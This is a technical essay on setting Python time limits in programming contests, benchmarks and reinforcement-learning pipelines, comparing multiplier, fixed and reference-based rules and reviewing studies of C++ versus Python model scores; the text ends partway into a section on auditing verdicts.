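An organiser can multiply the C++ time limit to get a Python limit without ever running a Python program. Suppose a C++ solution takes 0.5 seconds, the C++ limit is 2 seconds and Python is 50 times slower. The same solution in Python takes 25 seconds, but a multiplier of 4 allows only 8, and nobody notices until a contestant submits it. A judge who writes and times a Python solution during preparation can still shrink the input, lengthen the limit, look for a faster Python solution or drop the promise that Python solutions can pass.

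A Python solution that passes every test also shows that neither slow input reading nor deep recursion makes the task unsolvable in Python, which a time multiplier alone cannot show. Huber lists both as common problems at the Swiss Olympiad. He advises contestants to use a faster input function and warns that they may have to rewrite a recursive function as a loop to meet the limit. The Swiss organisers offer Python contestants the most support of any contest described here. They give extra time, recommend PyPy and guarantee that every task in the finals can be solved for full marks in Python. Huber gives the same guarantee for the second round.

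Even so, such a guarantee means only that some Python program passes. An expert judge may have spent hours removing slow steps from that program, and an ordinary program with the same algorithm can still time out. On Wormhole Sort, the optimised Python solution would have justified such a guarantee, although the direct translation failed. Whether ordinary Python programs pass therefore also depends on the margin between the judges' Python time and the limit. With the default Kattis margin, a contestant's program can take up to twice as long as the judges' Python solution and still pass.

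The guarantee also depends on the interpreter. The ICPC North America Qualifier's language page, *Python 3* (2025), lists a command that runs PyPy, despite the page's title. Someone who reuses such a problem and runs submissions under CPython with the original time limit may reject the Python solution that the judges used to show that the limit was fair.

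## How datasets, benchmarks and training pipelines set limits for Python

Developers who train or test models on contest problems usually run the programs on their own machines, so they can choose the interpreter and the time limit. They can reuse the contest's limit, multiply it, set one limit for every problem, or base the limit on how long a reference solution takes. They can also drop the problems that Python solutions can't finish in time, or ask the model for C++ instead.

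How loose a time limit can be depends on its purpose. *PROBE* is not meant to measure efficiency, and its limits mainly stop endless loops from stalling the evaluation, so accepting a slow algorithm does little harm. Limits this loose would not suit a benchmark that compares models with human contestants or a system that trains models to write efficient code.

### Keeping the contest limit

Datasets built from old contests often store each problem's original time limit, which ranges from 0.4 to 60 seconds in one public collection of Codeforces problems. Users of these datasets don't always apply the stored limits. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* takes 315 Codeforces problems from CodeContests, a dataset first built to evaluate DeepMind's code model AlphaCode, and runs every program with the same 5-second limit.

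The original contest limits are strict for Python. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, collected recent Codeforces problems for REFUTE, a benchmark in which models look for inputs that break faulty programs. The limits on those problems average 2.4 seconds and never exceed 15. The average is only slightly longer than the 2-second limit that the correct Python loop exceeded in the earlier examples.

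A Python program that passed the original contest can still fail when rerun. According to the documentation for CodeContests' execution code, *code contests*, the solutions supplied with the problems may not compile and run exactly as they did in the contest. By default, the code uses the Python 3.9 and 2.7 interpreters in the usual Linux locations, which are normally CPython, even for solutions that passed under PyPy. Users can select another interpreter, but they cannot tell from a stored limit which one the contest used.

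Keeping the limit therefore risks rejecting correct Python solutions. It also doesn't reliably filter out solutions that are too slow, because dataset builders often lack the contest's largest tests. Sinha and colleagues note that Codeforces doesn't fully publish the less trivial tests that break submissions.

### One limit for every problem

Many developers ignore the contest limits and choose a single value or a narrow range. *DeepCoder* (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on 24,000 contest problems, with a time limit of between 6 and 12 seconds for each test. One of its two judging systems reuses LiveCodeBench's evaluation code, so its results are consistent with that benchmark's published scores. The paper doesn't explain how each test's limit was chosen within that range.

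A fixed time limit gives Python much more extra time on some problems than on others. The table divides several fixed limits by three contest limits: 1 second, REFUTE's average of 2.4 seconds and its maximum of 15 seconds. A result below 1 means Python gets less time than the contest gave C++.

| Fixed limit | Contest limit 1 s | Contest limit 2.4 s | Contest limit 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 5 | 2.1 | 0.33 |
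| 6 s | 6 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 12 s | 12 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 30 s | 30 | 12.5 | 2 |

Organisers tend to set long limits on problems where the intended algorithm needs a lot of computing. A fixed limit therefore gives Python programs the least extra time on these problems, where they need it most. If the contest limit is 15 seconds, a fixed limit of 6 seconds could reject even a correct C++ program. If the contest limit is 1 second, the same fixed limit gives Python six times as long, a larger multiplier than in any contest described earlier.

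Smaller tests partly offset this by shortening running times, but they also narrow the time gap, so they replace one error with the other.

Some problems have hundreds of tests, so Luo and colleagues use only the 15 with the longest input text to try to keep the demanding ones. This works well when the input is a long list or a large graph, but less well when it is a single number. For example, 1,000 and 9,999 have the same number of digits, but a program that checks every triple of numbers up to the input takes about 1,000 times as long on the second.

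Much of the preference for short limits comes from the amount of computation that tests require. In each training step, Luo and colleagues judge programs for 1,024 problems on more than 100 sandboxes (isolated environments for running untrusted code). Suppose there is one program per problem, each sandbox runs one program at a time, and every program times out at 12 seconds on all 15 tests. The step would need 51 hours of processor time, or about 31 minutes on 100 sandboxes. If the judge stops at the first failed test, which an all-or-nothing reward allows, the step would take about 2 minutes. A longer limit for Python therefore adds much less computing time when the judge stops early.

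#### How often programs reach the limit

The number of timeouts is weak evidence about a time limit unless the tests are large. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* reports only one timeout among the 314 failures of two models that reasoned before writing code. The study counted a program as a timeout even if it also gave a wrong answer on another test, so few timeouts can have been recorded as wrong answers. It concludes that the models' main weakness is correctness rather than efficiency, but it used only a few public tests, which are too weak to support the claim about efficiency.

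Timeouts were much more common in *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models on 268 LiveCodeBench problems. The models averaged between 11.5 and 21.8 timeouts per run, or 8% to 19% of their failures. The two studies used different models and problems, so test size may not explain the whole difference. *X-Coder* interprets the timeouts as a sign that models need to write more efficient code, but some may instead have come from good algorithms that ran too slowly in Python.

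#### Why REFUTE can allow 30 seconds

In REFUTE, Sinha and colleagues give programs 30 seconds per input, about 12 times the average contest limit. The judge only checks whether a faulty program and a correct one give different outputs, so this limit, which would be very loose for judging solutions, can't turn a slow solution into a success. Human contestants wrote the 324 programs, 317 of them in C++. Sinha and colleagues chose submissions that gave wrong answers and left out those that exceeded the time or memory limit.

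The long limit also makes the choice of interpreter less important. Some of the original submissions used PyPy, but Sinha and colleagues ran all the Python programs under CPython and checked that this didn't change the programs' behaviour. The 30-second limit would be less safe in a benchmark that tests solutions written by models. In the earlier example, it would let the quadratic algorithm pass both in C++, which takes 4 seconds, and with NumPy, which takes 6.

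### Multiplying the contest limit

Multiplying each problem's time limit by a constant preserves the differences between limits, which a single limit for all problems removes. With a multiplier of 4, a 1-second limit becomes 4 seconds and a 15-second limit becomes 60 seconds. A correct Python program for the 15-second problem gets the time it probably needs, while a slow program for the 1-second problem is stopped after 4 seconds.

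Developers who use this rule adopt the organisers' C++ margins, which matter as much here as in contests. They usually can't tell the margin from the limit stored in the dataset, so they would need to time a C++ solution.

The multiplier also works as intended only if the developers' machine is about as fast as the contest's. If a busy training server runs programs at half the speed of the contest's machine, a multiplier of 4 has the effect of a multiplier of 2. Developers could detect this too by running the C++ reference solution on the server.

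### Limits from a reference solution

Timing a reference solution on the developers' own machine accounts for both the hardware and the tests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, set each problem's limit to three times the reference solution's running time, but never less than 10 seconds or more than 30. If the reference takes t seconds, the limit L is

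L = min(30, max(10, 3t))

Li and colleagues set a problem's time limit to three times the reference solution's running time, clamped between a minimum and a maximum. A problem without a reference solution gets 10 seconds. They call the 3 a "time limit multiplier", but contests multiply the C++ time limit, not a solution's running time.

| Reference solution | Three times that | Limit | Limit divided by reference time |
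|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.6 s | 10 s | 50 |
| 2 s | 6 s | 10 s | 5 |
| 5 s | 15 s | 15 s | 3 |
| 12 s | 36 s | 30 s | 2.5 |
| 35 s | 105 s | 30 s | 0.86 |

The factor of 3 determines the limit only when the reference solution takes between 3.3 and 10 seconds. If the reference is faster than that, the limit is 10 seconds. Many contest solutions finish in much less than 3.3 seconds, so for most problems the rule probably works like a fixed 10-second limit. A reference solution that takes more than 30 seconds fails its own limit.

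The language of the reference solution matters as much as the formula. Li and colleagues train and test on Python tasks, so with a Python reference the margin has to cover only the differences between Python programs, while with a C++ reference it has to cover the whole slowdown from C++ to Python. If the C++ reference runs in 0.2 seconds, a Python solution can take 50 times as long, but if it runs in 5 seconds, the Python solution can take only 3 times as long, a limit most Python loops would exceed.

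A time limit based on a Python reference solution can still be too short for plain Python if the reference relies heavily on compiled code. Suppose the intended algorithm takes 1 second in C++, 1.5 seconds with NumPy and 50 seconds as a plain Python loop. Timing the NumPy program gives a limit of 10 seconds, so the loop times out. Even if the developers had timed the loop instead, it would have exceeded the 30-second ceiling.

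The floor makes false positives more likely when tests are small. If the reference takes 0.01 seconds, a program can take 1,000 times as long and still pass. Li and colleagues cite contest guidelines as the model for their rule, but ICPC judges also time a program they want to reject, and the formula has no such check. In the earlier example, the 5-second Python loop would produce a 15-second limit, which would accept the quadratic NumPy program (6 seconds) and reject the quadratic loop (200 seconds).

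#### Using the slowest of several references

*PROBE* sets a separate limit for each language, at three times the running time of the slowest reference solution on its longest test. It recommends at least three references per language for each problem. If the Python references take 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, the limit is 4.5 seconds. A limit based on the fastest reference alone would be 0.6 seconds and would reject the slowest.

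This comes closest to the separate Python limit that the separation condition favours. It also allows for some of the variation in how people write the same algorithm. The stated rule has no floor or ceiling, so if all the reference solutions finish in 0.02 seconds, the limit is 0.06 seconds, and a brief delay on a busy machine could cause a timeout. A floor of a second or two would prevent that with little downside.

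The choice of references can also bias the limit in either direction. *PROBE* uses human submissions from Aizu and AtCoder, excluding those that the original sites had marked as incorrect. If only carefully optimised Python passed on a problem, all the references are likely to be fast, and three times the slowest one's running time may still be too little for an ordinary program. Conversely, one unusually slow reference raises the limit for every program on that problem. *PROBE* also excludes solutions with unusually complicated code, but that filter doesn't measure speed, so a short brute-force program could pass it.

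Small tests also remain an issue. When a problem had too few tests, the developers asked a language model to write more, but some inputs were too large for it to produce. They report that the tests exercise 97.1% of the lines in a sample of Python references. This is good evidence that the tests reach most of the code, but not that they expose slow algorithms, because a loop covers the same lines whether it runs ten times or ten million times.

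### Partial credit for programs that time out

Some training systems reward programs for each test they pass, which reduces the effect of a timeout on the reward. Wu and colleagues give a program a reward of 5 times the fraction of tests it passes, or −2 if it doesn't compile.

Suppose a problem has 18 tests, three of them large, and a correct Python loop times out only on those three. With partial credit, its reward is 5 × 15/18, or about 4.17, instead of 0. A brute-force program that times out only on the same three tests gets the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor the better algorithm. Partial credit does score both programs above one that fails most tests, which may help early in training.

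Li and colleagues compared all-or-nothing rewards with partial credit, which rewards a program for the fraction of tests it passes, using four combinations of model and training method. Partial credit changed the share of problems solved on the first attempt by between −2.2 and +0.3 percentage points. With 16 attempts per problem, it lowered the share solved in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. The researchers found that a program's pass rate was a poor measure of how close it was to a full solution, partly because brute force can pass many tests. The experiments didn't isolate timeouts, so they can't show how partial credit affects correct Python programs, but they suggest that developers can't rely on partial credit to make up for a badly chosen time limit.

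### Dropping problems that Python fails

Developers can also keep a simple time limit and remove the problems on which a known solution fails. Luo and colleagues keep only problems whose official solution passes every test, mainly to exclude problems with faulty or missing tests, which had produced misleading rewards in early experiments. If the official solution is in Python and is tested with the training time limit, this filter also removes problems where that solution is too slow.

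This filter prevents the worst false negatives, where no correct Python program can earn a reward, but it changes the mix of problems. Suppose a dataset has 800 problems that need little computing and 200 that need long loops. If the official Python solution passes on 95% of the first group and 40% of the second, the filter leaves 760 and 80. The share of problems with long loops falls from 20% to under 10%. The model then practices less on large tables and long simulations, and proportionally more on tasks that suit Python's built-in sorting and dictionaries.

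A benchmark with the same filter would hide this weakness because it would lack the same problems. It would also make models appear to handle Python's time limits better than they do. Publishing the number of problems dropped in each category would let readers see the shift.

Before dropping a problem, developers can check why its official solution failed. If the solution gives a wrong answer, either it or the test is probably faulty. If it times out, they can rerun it with ten times the limit. If it then passes, the tests are usable and the problem needs either a longer limit or a faster interpreter.

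As with the contests' guarantees, one passing solution doesn't mean that ordinary Python programs will pass. It also doesn't show that the tests reject slow algorithms. To check that, developers would need to run a program known to be slow, and drop or repair the problem if that program passes.

#### Problems without an official solution

Wu and colleagues generate their own problems, so they have no official solutions to run. Other models write several Python solutions to each problem, about eight on average in the full dataset. The system runs these solutions on generated inputs and treats the most common output for each input as the correct answer. It then selects the solution that scores best, giving more weight to harder tests, and checks it on tests held back from the selection. Running the programs catches timeouts that a syntax check would miss. In a comparison on 64,000 problems,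 a model trained on solutions selected this way outperformed one trained on unchecked solutions.

Timeouts could do more damage when expected answers are chosen by majority vote than in an ordinary judge, because they might change those answers. Suppose five of eight solutions use the correct algorithm but time out on the largest input, while the other three use a fast shortcut and agree on a wrong output. If the vote counts only programs that finish, the wrong output becomes the expected answer, and the judge will later reject correct programs in any language. Developers can reduce this risk by setting a much longer time limit when they create the tests, since they do that only once, while the judge runs the tests throughout training.

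The extra checking still takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues report that verifying 200,000 problems takes 1.6 million generated solutions and 24 million test runs, or 15 runs per solution. Allowing one more second per run could add up to 6,700 hours of processor time.

#### Selecting the hardest problems

Some developers instead select problems with low pass rates, which could raise the share of unfair problems. In *DRIVE*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on about 9,000 contest problems. They then narrowed a set of 175 LiveCodeBench problems to the 72 with the lowest pass rates, then to 50 and finally to 25. A pass rate can be low because the problem is hard or because correct Python usually times out, and without a check for timeouts, this method would keep both kinds of problem.

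Zhu and colleagues reward programs according to test results but don't state a time limit, so readers can't tell how often programs might have timed out. In a smaller experiment with four problems, the pass rate on one stayed at about 12.5% throughout training. They attribute this to the problem's difficulty and may well be right. The verdicts on the failed programs would show whether timeouts contributed.

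The method raised the model's first-attempt success on a set of recent Codeforces problems from 11.5% before reinforcement learning to 18.2% after it, so the selected problems were evidently useful for training. But a developer who copies the method with a stricter time limit could select a different and less useful set of "hard" problems.

The same uncertainty affects problems that a model never solves. Li and colleagues found that 774 of their 3,521 training problems remained unsolved whichever reward they used. Their time limit was at least 10 seconds, so timeouts of correct programs probably explain only a minority of these. Recording the verdicts would give a first indication of how many, and running each problem's official Python solution would give a better one.

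### Switching to C++

If models write C++, developers can apply the contest's time limit as the organisers intended, without estimating a slowdown factor for Python or choosing between CPython and PyPy. The *OJBench* benchmark already accepts C++ alongside Python.

Developers still have to reproduce the contest's conditions. Sinha and colleagues ran their programs on Windows, as Codeforces does, and copied its C++ compiler settings, including the optimisation level and a 256 MB stack. The original programs used several versions of C++, but they compiled them all under the 2023 standard and checked that the programs still behaved the same way. This setup takes more preparation than running a Python file, but the procedure is the same for every problem.

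Switching to C++ without shortening the limit would make slow positives more common. If C++ runs 100 million simple steps a second, a quadratic program can handle an input of about 24,000 items in 6 seconds. In Python, at a fiftieth of the speed, it can handle only about 3,500. Tests with 10,000 items would therefore reject the quadratic program in Python but accept it in C++.

Models' ability in C++ doesn't seem to be a major obstacle. *PROBE* tested six models in five languages and found that they generally did better in Python, C++ and Java than in C and Rust. Those models are now old, but newer ones are unlikely to be worse at C++.

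The greater drawback of C++ training is that it gives a model no direct practice in writing fast Python. Wu and colleagues describe cases in which their model recalled C++ submissions and tried to translate them into Python. The translation can use the right algorithm and still fail, as the direct translation did on USACO's Wormhole Sort. Training only in C++ would not teach a model when a Python program needs a different algorithm or more help from compiled code.

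Developers who want good Python programs can instead train on both languages and give each its own limit. The C++ programs would show whether the model can find an efficient algorithm, and the Python programs would show whether it can make that algorithm run fast enough in Python. This doubles the number of limits to set and check, but if only the Python program timed out, that would suggest the cause was the language rather than the algorithm.

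### The methods compared

| Method | Documented values and uses | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the contest limit | Average of 2.4 s and maximum of 15 s on the problems that Sinha and colleagues collected | Rejects correct Python; small tests can still let slow algorithms pass |
| One limit for every problem | 5 s in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*; 6–12 s per test for Luo and colleagues, who don't explain the range; 30 s for Sinha and colleagues, for human-written programs only | Too short for heavy problems and too long for light ones |
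| Multiply the contest limit | 2 or 4 in the contests described earlier | Depends on the organisers' margin and the speed of the machine |
| Multiply one reference solution's time | 3 times, held between 10 and 30 s, for Li and colleagues | Accepts slow algorithms on small tests; rejects ordinary Python if the reference is much faster |
| Multiply the slowest reference's time | 3 times, separately for each language, in *PROBE* | One slow reference loosens the limit; very fast references can make it too tight |
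| Drop problems that known solutions fail | The official solution must pass for Luo and colleagues; Wu and colleagues select the best-scoring generated solution | Shifts the data towards problems that are easy in Python |
| Ask for C++ | *OJBench* accepts C++ and Python | No practice in fast Python; slow algorithms pass if the limit stays long |
| Undocumented | Zhu and colleagues state no time limit | Readers can't tell which error is more likely |

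## The same problems solved in C++ and in Python

If time limits designed for C++ reject correct Python solutions, a model should solve more problems when it writes C++. Several groups have tested this by giving the same model the same problems in both languages. On the tests from the original contests, the strongest models usually do better in C++. On easier problems with a generous time limit, models score about the same in both languages. Models trained mainly on Python do far worse in C++ on every benchmark.

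### Tests from the original contests

Quan and colleagues had a bot submit each model's programs to Codeforces, where they ran on the same machines, with the same hidden tests and time limits, as human contestants' programs. The 387 problems came from 54 contests held between May and November 2024, and each model had up to eight attempts at each problem.

The results are Elo ratings, the scale that Codeforces uses to rank contestants. If a model finishes in place m in a contest, its rating for that contest is the value of r that solves

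m = Σᵢ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

where rᵢ is the rating of human contestant i. Each term is the probability that contestant i beats someone rated r. A model rated 100 points above a contestant should beat that person 64% of the time. Timeouts can lower a rating even when a later attempt passes, because each failed attempt carries a penalty.

Every model that Quan and colleagues tested in both languages earned a higher rating in C++. Models also did better when told to use C++ than when free to use any language, in which case they nearly always used Python. A model's average rating over the 54 contests has a standard deviation of about 50 points, so a small advantage for C++ in one model could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain an advantage in every model.

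Quan and colleagues attribute the difference to the speed of C++. That is plausible, since Codeforces gives Python no extra time. But they don't report how many Python programs timed out, and the ratings would look the same if the models simply made fewer mistakes in C++.

*OJBench* has harder problems, 159 from China's National Olympiad in Informatics and 73 from ICPC contests. It uses the organisers' tests, about 32 per problem. Each model wrote eight programs per problem. The paper doesn't state the time limits, so readers can't tell whether Python programs got extra time. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

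| Model | Python | C++ | C++ minus Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.30 | 46.12 | +12.82 |
| o3-mini | 31.79 | 40.25 | +8.46 |
| o1 | 26.45 | 33.24 | +6.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.91 | 44.26 | +5.35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.24 | 15.41 | +11.17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 18.27 | 14.71 | −3.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.02 | 25.97 | −0.05 |
| OlympicCoder-32B | 15.41 | 16.27 | +0.86 |
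| OlympicCoder-7B | 8.78 | 8.24 | −0.54 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 17.83 | 10.40 | −7.43 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8.94 | 0.97 | −7.97 |

For o4-mini, the 12.8-point lead in C++ amounts to about 30 of the 232 problems. The gap remained with eight tries per problem, when o4-mini solved 48.7% in Python and 61.2% in C++. Extra tries would probably have narrowed the gap if the Python failures had been occasional slips, so the model seems to have failed repeatedly on the same problems. This could happen if the time limit were too short for Python, or if the model couldn't write some necessary data structure in Python.

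The models in the bottom two rows show the opposite pattern. They are distilled models, meaning developers trained them on answers written by a larger model, here DeepSeek-R1. OlympicCoder was also distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but using its C++ solutions to contest problems, and it does about equally well in both languages. *OJBench* attributes the contrast to this difference in training data.

Neither explanation fits the two Claude rows well. Without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved more than three times as many problems in C++ as in Python, but with it the model did better in Python on the same tests. Without extended reasoning, it also solved only 20% of the easy problems in Python, compared with 48% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The low Python scores without extended reasoning seem more likely to come from faulty code or badly formatted answers than from slow programs.

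### Giving the model the algorithm

A model may choose a different algorithm in each language. *Idea First, Code Later* largely removes this difference by giving models an editorial, a written explanation of the algorithm that contest organisers publish after the event. Its 83 problems come from four ICPC contests in Asia and three exams in a competitive programming course in Singapore. Each problem has its official tests and its own time and memory limits.

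Each model wrote one program per problem in each of three settings: from the statement alone, after writing its own editorial, and with the editorial written by the problem's setter or tester. The main experiment tested 19 models in C++, and some of them also wrote Python. Of those, nearly every model did better in C++ in nearly every setting.

The setting with the expert's editorial comes closest to isolating the effect of the language. Both programs should use the same algorithm, so most of the remaining failures must come from writing the code or from running it within the limits. C++ still leads in this setting, which points to coding errors or speed. A lead only when models had to find the algorithm themselves would have suggested that they reason better about contest problems when they expect to write C++.

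Coding errors remain common even when models are given the expert's editorial. The editorial raised GPT-5's C++ score from 67.5% to 83.1% and Claude Opus 4's from 21.7% to 47.0%, so Claude Opus 4 still failed more than half of the problems after being told how to solve them. A model may make such errors more often in one language than in the other. The editorials may also suit C++ better. One calls for a segment tree, a structure that stores results for parts of a list so that a program can use them to answer questions about ranges of the list. A Python version usually needs plain loops, which are slow.

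C++ programs can also time out when they follow a correct plan. An expert checked 22 editorials written by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 and judged 15 of them correct. Of the C++ programs that followed those 15, 12 passed, two timed out and one crashed. So even when the plan is known to be correct, a Python timeout can be blamed on the language only if the C++ program for the same problem passes.

Each model had one attempt at each of 83 problems, so one problem changes its score by 1.2 percentage points. A lead of a few points for a single model means little, and the consistency of the lead across models is stronger evidence.

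### LiveCodeBench in both languages

LiveCodeBench originally accepted only Python. In *OpenCodeReasoning-II*, Ahmad, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) built a C++ version of the benchmark from 279 of its problems, 175 from AtCoder and 104 from LeetCode, a site for practising job interview questions. Most models they tested did better in Python. Eight of the models also appear in *OJBench*, so the gaps can be compared. The table shows the five largest.

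| Model | LiveCodeBench, Python | LiveCodeBench, C++ | *OJBench*, Python | *OJBench*, C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.6 | 59.9 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 61.3 | 55.9 | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.3 | 61.9 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| OlympicCoder-32B | 57.4 | 51.4 | 15.4 | 16.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 58.1 | 36.9 | 17.8 | 10.4 |

The first four models lose between 2 and 6 points on LiveCodeBench when they switch from Python to C++, but nothing on *OJBench*. Their training is the same in both cases, so a general weakness in C++ can't explain the difference. Harder problems with heavier tests would explain it, because more Python programs would run out of time. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B doesn't fit this pattern, because it loses fewer points on *OJBench* than on LiveCodeBench but a larger share of its score.

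The shift could also come from training data. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* points out that models may have learned contest techniques mostly from C++ code, because human contestants prefer it. Olympiad problems depend more on those techniques than interview questions do, so C++ results could improve relative to Python on *OJBench* even if no Python program timed out.

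*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny et al., 2026) extended LiveCodeBench to 12 languages and tested 24 models on problems published between February and May 2025. It ran Python under CPython 3.11 and gave every language the same 6 seconds and 4 GB of memory per test. The study appeared in June 2026, but its models date from 2025 or earlier. The table shows results for a few of them, averaged over ten runs. Ruby is interpreted, like Python, while Go and Rust compile to machine code, like C++.

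| Model | Python | Ruby | C++ | Go | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1 | 70.2 | 72.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0 | 49.4 | 75.8 | 56.7 | 47.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 55.0 | 63.1 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 18.3 | 44.2 | 11.5 | 2.8 |

The five highest-scoring models all did 1.2 to 2.1 points better in C++ than in Python. Scores typically varied by two to four points from run to run, so none of these leads is convincing alone. But C++ also led for all five models when Ivanova and colleagues repeated the test with two other settings for the randomness of the models' answers, so the advantage, though small, is probably real.

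With a 6-second limit on these problems, a model's familiarity with a language evidently affects its score much more than the language's speed does. If speed decided the scores, Go and Rust should have beaten Python too. GPT-OSS-120B's scores in all five languages are within 2.4 points of each other, and its Ruby score is level with its Rust score even though Ruby is much slower. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scores 26 points lower in Rust than in Python, although a Rust program would usually run many times faster.

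### How training data changes the gap

Ahmad and colleagues also ran the experiment that best shows the effect of training data. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 1.4 million Python solutions and 1.1 million C++ solutions to contest problems. The researchers then trained copies of the same starting models on the Python solutions, the C++ solutions or both, and tested each copy in both languages.

| Model size | Training solutions | Python score | C++ score | Python minus C++ |
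|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Python only | 54.9 | 1.7 | +53.2 |
| 7 billion parameters | C++ only | 36.0 | 45.3 | −9.3 |
| 7 billion parameters | Both | 55.2 | 51.9 | +3.3 |
| 32 billion parameters | Python only | 60.5 | 16.0 | +44.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | C++ only | 56.6 | 56.4 | +0.2 |
| 32 billion parameters | Both | 62.1 | 59.4 | +2.7 |

Every row uses the same benchmark, so time limits can't explain the differences between rows. Changing the training data shifted the gap between C++ and Python by 44 points for the larger model and 62 for the smaller one, while the largest lead for C++ in *OJBench* was 13 points. We can therefore learn little about time limits by comparing the two languages unless the model was trained similarly in both.

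Training on both languages doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. The Python set was larger, and its solutions may also have been better, because the teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, scored higher in Python than in C++ on this benchmark. Either advantage could hide a small loss caused by timeouts.

Ability transferred much better from C++ to Python than in the other direction. The larger model scored 56.6% in Python after training only on C++, 3.9 points below the copy trained only on Python. Ahmad and colleagues say that dataset size doesn't fully explain the asymmetry, and they leave the cause open. The result suggests that developers who switch to training on C++ can keep most of a large model's skill in Python, at least on problems like these. It doesn't show whether the model's Python would run fast enough for a strict contest limit.

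### Separating timeouts from other failures

Part of the gap between languages comes from time limits, and the rest would remain without them. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems in C++ and 50 in Python. When the timed-out programs are rerun with no limit, four of the C++ programs and nine of the Python programs give correct answers. The totals become 64 and 59, so the gap falls from 10 problems to 5, and time limits accounted for half of it.

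Counting timeouts without rerunning the programs gives a rougher answer. The judge in *Idea First, Code Later* reports only the first failure, so a wrong answer on an early test can hide a timeout on a later one, and vice versa. Rerunning the programs with no time limit settles this, but it also accepts brute-force solutions, so someone still has to check whether the algorithm is fast enough. Another method is to translate the timed-out program into C++ and submit it under the original limit.

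*Code Generation with Small Language Models* (Souza, Gheyi and colleagues, 2025) reports both timeout counts and a few translations. It covers 280 Codeforces problems, 20 at each difficulty rating from 800 to 2100, with three programs per problem submitted to the site. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, solved 63.6% of the problems in Python and 61.1% in C++.

| Result for Phi-4 | Problems |
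|---|---|
| Solved in both languages | 143 |
| Solved only in Python | 35 |
| Solved only in C++ | 28 |
| Solved in neither | 74 |

The totals differ by only seven problems, but many problems were solved only in C++ and many others only in Python. Some of this is chance, because Phi-4 solved 48.3% of the problems with one Python attempt and 63.6% with three, so two separate sets of Python attempts would also have solved somewhat different problems. Souza and colleagues didn't run a second set in the same language, which would have shown how much difference to expect from chance alone.

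For the 28 problems solved only in C++, they list 12 timeouts, 18 wrong answers and 9 runtime errors (crashes) among the Python submissions. These add up to 39, more than the 28 problems but fewer than the 84 submissions, so they probably counted each type of failure once per problem. If so, Python timed out on at most 12 of the 28 problems. If all 12 had passed with more time, the Python score would have risen from 63.6% to 67.9%.

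The figure of 4.3 points probably overestimates how much the time limit lowered Phi-4's Python score on these problems, because some of the 12 programs may have used slow algorithms. It also leaves out problems that Phi-4 solved in neither language, where a correct Python program may have timed out while the C++ version failed for another reason. Without timeout counts for C++, nobody can work out the limit's effect on the gap between the two scores. But Phi-4 did better in Python overall even though the limit may well have made it fail several problems, so a gap in Python's favor can hide the effect of a time limit.

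One of the researchers, an experienced contestant, also examined 21 of the 102 problems that Phi-4 had failed in Python. On three of them, the algorithm seemed right but the program timed out. The researchers asked Phi-4 to rewrite these three programs in C++ without changing the logic, and two then passed. The third needed a faster algorithm. Python was the most likely cause of the other two timeouts, although Phi-4 may have made other improvements while rewriting those programs.

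If the sample is typical, about ten of the 102 failures would have passed in C++ with the same logic, or 3.5% of all 280 problems. An estimate based on two programs could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, but it is of the same order as the 4.3 points from the timeout counts. On another problem in the sample, the Python program was correct but inefficient. The reviewer concluded that it needed lists instead of dictionaries and loops instead of recursive functions. Those changes would speed up the Python program, so even where C++ would have avoided a timeout, better Python code might also pass.

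Timeout rates also depend heavily on the model. In the same study, 39.3% of the Python programs by Google's Gemma 3 12B timed out, compared with 10% for the older Gemma 2 9B. Both models were given the same problems and the same judge, so most of the difference must come from how they wrote their programs, including the algorithms they chose. A high timeout rate in Python is therefore weak evidence of an unfair limit unless the same model's C++ programs time out less often.

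Timeouts may matter more for strong models, which make fewer other mistakes. Souza and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the 38 problems that another strong model, o3-mini-high, had failed, and it solved three. For the remaining 35, they list 30 timeouts and 14 wrong answers, but no C++ results for comparison. *OJBench* also found that timeouts were the most common failure when models retried after seeing the judge's verdict, and that models had trouble fixing them. The paper takes this as a sign that models struggle to design efficient algorithms. But it doesn't separate those timeouts by language, so its results don't show how many came from good algorithms written in Python, or how much of o4-mini's 13-point lead in C++ came from the time limit.

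## Checking verdicts against known answers: correct programs rejected and slow programs accepted

To check a dataset's verdicts, researchers can take programs whose true verdicts they already know, judge them with the dataset's tests and time limits, and count the disagreements. This is more direct than comparing a model's C++ and Python scores, because a gap between those scores doesn't show whether the programs that timed out deserved to pass. These audits have found many slow programs that pass, mainly because the tests are too small. They have found few correct programs that time out, but their methods would miss many of them.

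### Measuring both errors

An audit sorts programs into four groups.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Wrong or too slow program | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Three measures summarise the counts:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

True negative rate = TN / (TN + FP)

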